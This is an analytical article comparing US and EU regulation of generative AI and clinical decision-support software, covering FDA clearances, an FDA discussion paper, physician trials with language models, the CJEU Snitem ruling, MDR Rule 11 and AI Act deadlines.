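Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, instead of a score or a category. In September 2026, Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI or a large language model (*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive the same that month.

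UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. On 25 June 2026 its maker announced clearance for what it called the first medical device software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The company's announcement appears to conflict with the health department's statement.

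The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" through which patients can report blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. It does not mention a language model. The doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. A separate part of the software calculates each dose from those settings, and any later update must keep the calculation deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The FDA classified the product as a drug-dose calculator. The summary reports tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but no clinical study.

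Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation while written rules decide the dose. The consultancy could not establish whether the June announcement concerned this clearance or a newer one. If Innolitics is right, the main danger is that the model passes the wrong facts to the rules, rather than inventing a dose. For example, a correct rule could produce a harmful dose if the model recorded a spoken blood sugar of 115 as 150. The product may also be missing from counts of AI devices because its summary contains none of the AI-related terms the FDA searches for.

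Some imaging devices use foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared one such device, which detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are. Language models are also foundation models, but DeepHealth's product doesn't write text, and it does the same job for the doctor as older detection software.

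Software that drafts a radiologist's report directly from the image would be generative, and none had reached the market by late November 2026. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes one such product as for investigational use only. The designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and faster review but does not allow sales, and only 16% of devices that received it have been authorised. In a pilot study, showing radiologists a draft cut their reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). The FDA would not enforce its device rules against software that wrote a similar report from the radiologist's own findings, provided that the software met the agency's other conditions.

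Some generative products also reach patients through TEMPO, a new FDA pilot that lets companies collect data on real patients without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive names one participant, Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI devices. According to RAPS's *Generative AI* (2024), the committee recommended ways to track the devices' performance after sale. At a 2025 meeting on digital mental health devices, experts worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support, and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

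On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public. Under the approach it outlines, the FDA would judge a product's risk on two scales. The first scale runs from information that doesn't direct the user, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output (Covington, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to recognise mistakes.

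Language models are harder to test than a device with three possible outputs, because no company can try every question and answer. The paper therefore proposes what the FDA calls competency assessment, modelled loosely on how doctors train. The product would first take benchmark tests, and a second stage, "clinical confirmation", would check whether it performs as intended in clinical use. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers of the underlying models could send the FDA confidential files about them, so that companies building on those models would not need to see the confidential information.

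Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that one of OpenEvidence's models answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. With a perfect score already reached, a test of this kind can no longer separate the best products. It also includes little about how to treat a particular patient, which is what doctors mostly ask.

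The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance. It proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It also concerns devices, so any resulting policy would not apply to a service that passes the four tests. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the public sent hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. Under the exemption, by contrast, the doctor is supposed to catch the errors.

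### Is light oversight justified?

Defenders of light oversight can point out that the FDA doesn't review textbooks or journals, and that a doctor without OpenEvidence would use a search engine, a colleague or memory. Some trials suggest that language models improve on those alternatives. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

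An earlier trial by much the same team found no clear benefit for diagnosis. Among fifty physicians, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with their usual resources. The model alone scored far higher than the doctors without it, so many doctors evidently didn't make good use of its answers. An exemption that relies on doctors to correct the software assumes that their judgement improves the result, but in this trial it seems to have made the result worse.

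Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from a language model. One group received advice with errors planted in half of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice, even though all of the physicians had been trained to use AI. The researchers planted far more errors than a good product would make, so the trial shows how much errors can lower doctors' scores but not how often errors occur.

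These trials used written cases. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool used during real visits. It reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Their 2025 study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and a tool that interrupts with warnings differs from one that answers questions.

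On this evidence, requiring a full review of each version of these tools before doctors could use it would probably do more harm than good, especially since companies replace their models several times a year. But the evidence doesn't justify leaving makers with no duty to test treatment advice or report serious errors. The American Medical Association has asked for oversight proportionate to risk. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening."

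No published trial shows whether OpenEvidence's answers lead to better or worse treatment. The company's hospital deployments make such a trial feasible, because a health system could give the service to some clinics months before others and compare their prescribing errors, admissions and deaths.

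## Europe, where rule-based software is a medical device

In the European Union, a program that checks a patient's prescriptions for dangerous combinations is a medical device, and a company generally needs a certificate from an outside body before launching one. In the United States, Congress removed software like the warfarin warning from the FDA's authority in 2016. The difference suggests that such software doesn't escape FDA review just because it is simple and readable.

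### A company that wanted its software regulated

The leading European case began because Philips France wanted its decision support software to count as a medical device, whereas American software companies have fought to keep such software out of the device definition. Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017) describes the product, IntelliSpace Critical Care and Anesthesia (ICCA), which Philips France sold for use by doctors in anaesthesia and intensive care. When a doctor wrote a prescription, ICCA used the patient's data to detect side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices*.

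France required software that helps doctors prescribe to pass a national certification. EU Law Radar's *Case C-329/16, SNITEM* traces the requirement to the cost of brand-name drugs, since the state would approve only software that, for example, told doctors about generic medicines and their prices. Philips and Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, challenged the requirement at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Fieldfisher explains that they argued many of these products already had to carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU law, and that a second, national certification restricted trade in them. Because this argument depended on the software being a medical device, the Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether software could be a device if it helped doctors prescribe but never acted on the body.

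The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) that a program is a medical device if it automatically compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of interactions or excessive doses. It was the court's first ruling on stand-alone medical software, according to Bristows' *Digital Health* (2017). The judges applied two conditions, one about the software's purpose and one about its action. Such a program has a medical purpose because it helps to prevent or treat disease. It doesn't have to act directly on the body, because EU legislators defined devices by their purpose and not by how they produce their effect.

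The judges also described software that is not a device, such as programs that only store or transmit records, name a drug's generic equivalent or repeat the contraindications in the manufacturer's instructions. By this reasoning, the drug-pair table is a reference book when doctors search a digital copy by hand, and it becomes a device once software checks a particular patient's medication list against it. The judges did not ask whether the doctor could check the basis for the warning, which is one of the four tests in American law.

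The Court of Justice agreed with Philips. Lexgo's *Court of Justice Finds Prescription-support Software to Be a Medical Device* (2017) explains that a member state can't impose its own certification on device software that carries the CE mark.

### Rule 11

In 2017, the EU directive then in force let makers put most stand-alone medical software in class I, the lowest of four classes, and declare for themselves that it met the requirements. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the directive in May 2021, and its Rule 11 sets the class of software.

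| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Monitors processes in the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

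The maker of a device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have designated to assess products. Rule 11 leaves almost no medical software in class I, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz.

Read literally, the rule could put the warfarin warning in class III, because a doctor's decision about that drug pair could kill the patient. EU guidance from 2019 is more lenient, since it also considers how directly the doctor relies on the software. It uses the international regulators' grid that the FDA used in its 2019 draft and later dropped. On this grid, software that only informs a decision is in class IIa, even if the patient's condition is critical. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a patient is one of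 the guidance's examples of class IIa. The FDA gives a very similar program as an example of software that is not a device.

### One interaction checker under two laws

Suppose a company sells the same drug-interaction checker, with the same table and the same warning about warfarin, on both sides of the Atlantic.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Not a device, if a doctor can check the basis for the warning | Device, at least class IIa |
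| Who decides that it may go on sale | The company | A notified body |
| Clinical evidence required | None | A clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report them as device incidents | The company must report them, most within 15 days |
| If the company hides its sources | It becomes a device | It is still a device |
| If a neural network replaces the table | Still exempt, if a doctor can check the basis | Still a device, and the AI Act will also apply |

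The technology is identical in both columns, so the checker's exemption in the United States comes from the statute.

European review doesn't establish whether the checker helps patients. For class IIa software, a notified body examines the company's quality system and a sample of its technical files, and the law does not require a randomised trial. Each hospital still decides which warnings interrupt its doctors, so a certified product could cause as much alert fatigue as an uncertified one. The duty to report serious incidents is probably the more useful difference from the American system, because agencies there had to judge the risks of this software from voluntary reports.

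European law also covers software that hospitals write for themselves. The broken amiodarone reminder in Boston used patients' records to prompt a medical test, so it would probably be a device in Europe. A hospital that makes a device for its own use doesn't need a certificate, but it must run a quality system, justify not buying an equivalent product, review how the device performs in use and correct faults. Careful review might have revealed that the reminder had stopped appearing.

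### Law on paper and software in use

Many European hospitals may still be using interaction checkers that no outside body has assessed. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains that legislators extended the MDR's transition periods several times because notified bodies could not keep up. Under a 2023 extension, software that its maker had placed in class I under the old directive can stay on sale until the end of 2028, provided the maker applied to a notified body by May 2024 and does not significantly change the product's design or purpose. A checker on the market since 2019 may therefore be supported only by its maker's own declaration, which is similar to the American position.

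It is hard to find out how common this is, because the EU has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's and no list of certified decision support software. Its device database, EUDAMED, covers all kinds of device, from bandages to pacemakers. The AI Act's public register is for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so most medical devices won't be in it. The European example therefore shows that the same software has a different status under a different law, but not whether hospitals there use more deep learning, or fewer alerts, than American ones.

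### What the AI Act adds

The MDR applies to both written rules and neural networks, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between them. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons". The X-ray network is an AI system under this definition and the drug-pair table is not.

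Some handwritten rules count as AI, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists expert systems among AI technologies. The 1970s antibiotic program MYCIN would probably be covered, because it chained hundreds of rules. A modern product that combines many rules to reach a conclusion nobody wrote down could be a borderline case.

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. Nearly all AI medical devices meet this condition because of Rule 11, and only some that their makers certify themselves may not, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on training data, risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. They must also make the system transparent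 enough for users to interpret its output, but the Act doesn't require an ECG network, for example, to give a reason for each result.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. If a company sells one copy of its stroke software in July 2028, it can go on selling that version to private hospitals for years, while a competitor that launches in September must comply at once. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve older networks.

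### Proposals to ease the rules

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to both layers of regulation (*Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, 2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the revision is meant to address problems including uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices.

The first change would make class I the default for medical software, with higher classes for riskier uses. Companies with class I products would not need a notified body (Baker McKenzie, 2025). RAPS reports that Al Khayat, a Commission official, told a meeting that the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk, using the international grid, but that it was hard to "take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

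Some supporters of the aim criticize the wording. Gleiss Lutz warns that software could end up in class IIa merely because doctors use it in "non-serious situations", which would leave class I almost as empty as before. COCIR, an industry association, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. For example, the maker of the interaction checker could argue that its warning only informs the doctor, while a regulator could answer that a missed warning about warfarin risks causing a fatal bleed.

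The second change would have removed medical devices from most of the AI Act. Industry groups wanted a single set of rules, but CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, argued that the change would remove safeguards such as human oversight and checks for bias and declining performance. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to keep devices under the Act but move machinery out of it. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection.

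Easing Rule 11 could still achieve part of what the second change would have done, because a neural network moved to class I would not need review by a notified body and so would not be high-risk under the AI Act either.

The device reform is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). EU governments must also agree before the reform can take effect, so Rule 11 still applies as written.

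The reform would also loosen requirements unrelated to a device's class. According to Gleiss Lutz, certificates, which now last at most five years, could become permanent, subject to periodic reviews. Some companies could prove safety and performance without clinical data, and the deadline for reporting many serious incidents would rise from 15 to 30 days. The smallest companies would pay notified bodies at most half the standard fee.

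### A certified language model

Prof. Valmed, a language model that advises doctors, received Europe's CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (Fraser, 2026) describes it as the first such model to do so. Prof. Valmed searches a curated database of guidelines and published studies, and ChatGPT 4.0 answers the doctor's question from the results. OpenEvidence works in much the same way, and American doctors use it without FDA review.

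In a study that Fraser cites, Prof. Valmed did no better than a general language model at suggesting rare diagnoses in rheumatology, the specialty for joint and autoimmune diseases. The test was narrow and probably unfavourable to Prof. Valmed, because the tool searches guidelines, which mostly concern common diseases. The result is still a reason not to read too much into the certificate, since a notified body checks whether a product does what its maker claims, not whether it outperforms an uncertified chatbot.

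Fraser, a cardiologist, goes further and concludes that language models are not yet reliable enough for clinical decisions. The studies in the same article are more mixed. In one, nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with or without an experimental medical language model. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used the model found errors in 13% of the assessments made with it and 24% of those made without it. But 6.5% of the model's responses contained made-up information likely to matter clinically, such as a finding that was not in the patient's reports. Whether fewer errors overall would justify that risk depends on how often doctors notice the made-up information.

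Certification may also slow improvement. According to Fraser, Prof. Valmed runs on a model that newer generations have long surpassed. To switch models, its maker would have to show that the new version is still safe and performs as claimed. If it made a significant change after August 2028, it would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. American services can replace their models several times a year without seeking approval. A European doctor may therefore have to choose between a certified tool with an older model and a newer general chatbot whose maker says it is not intended for medical use.
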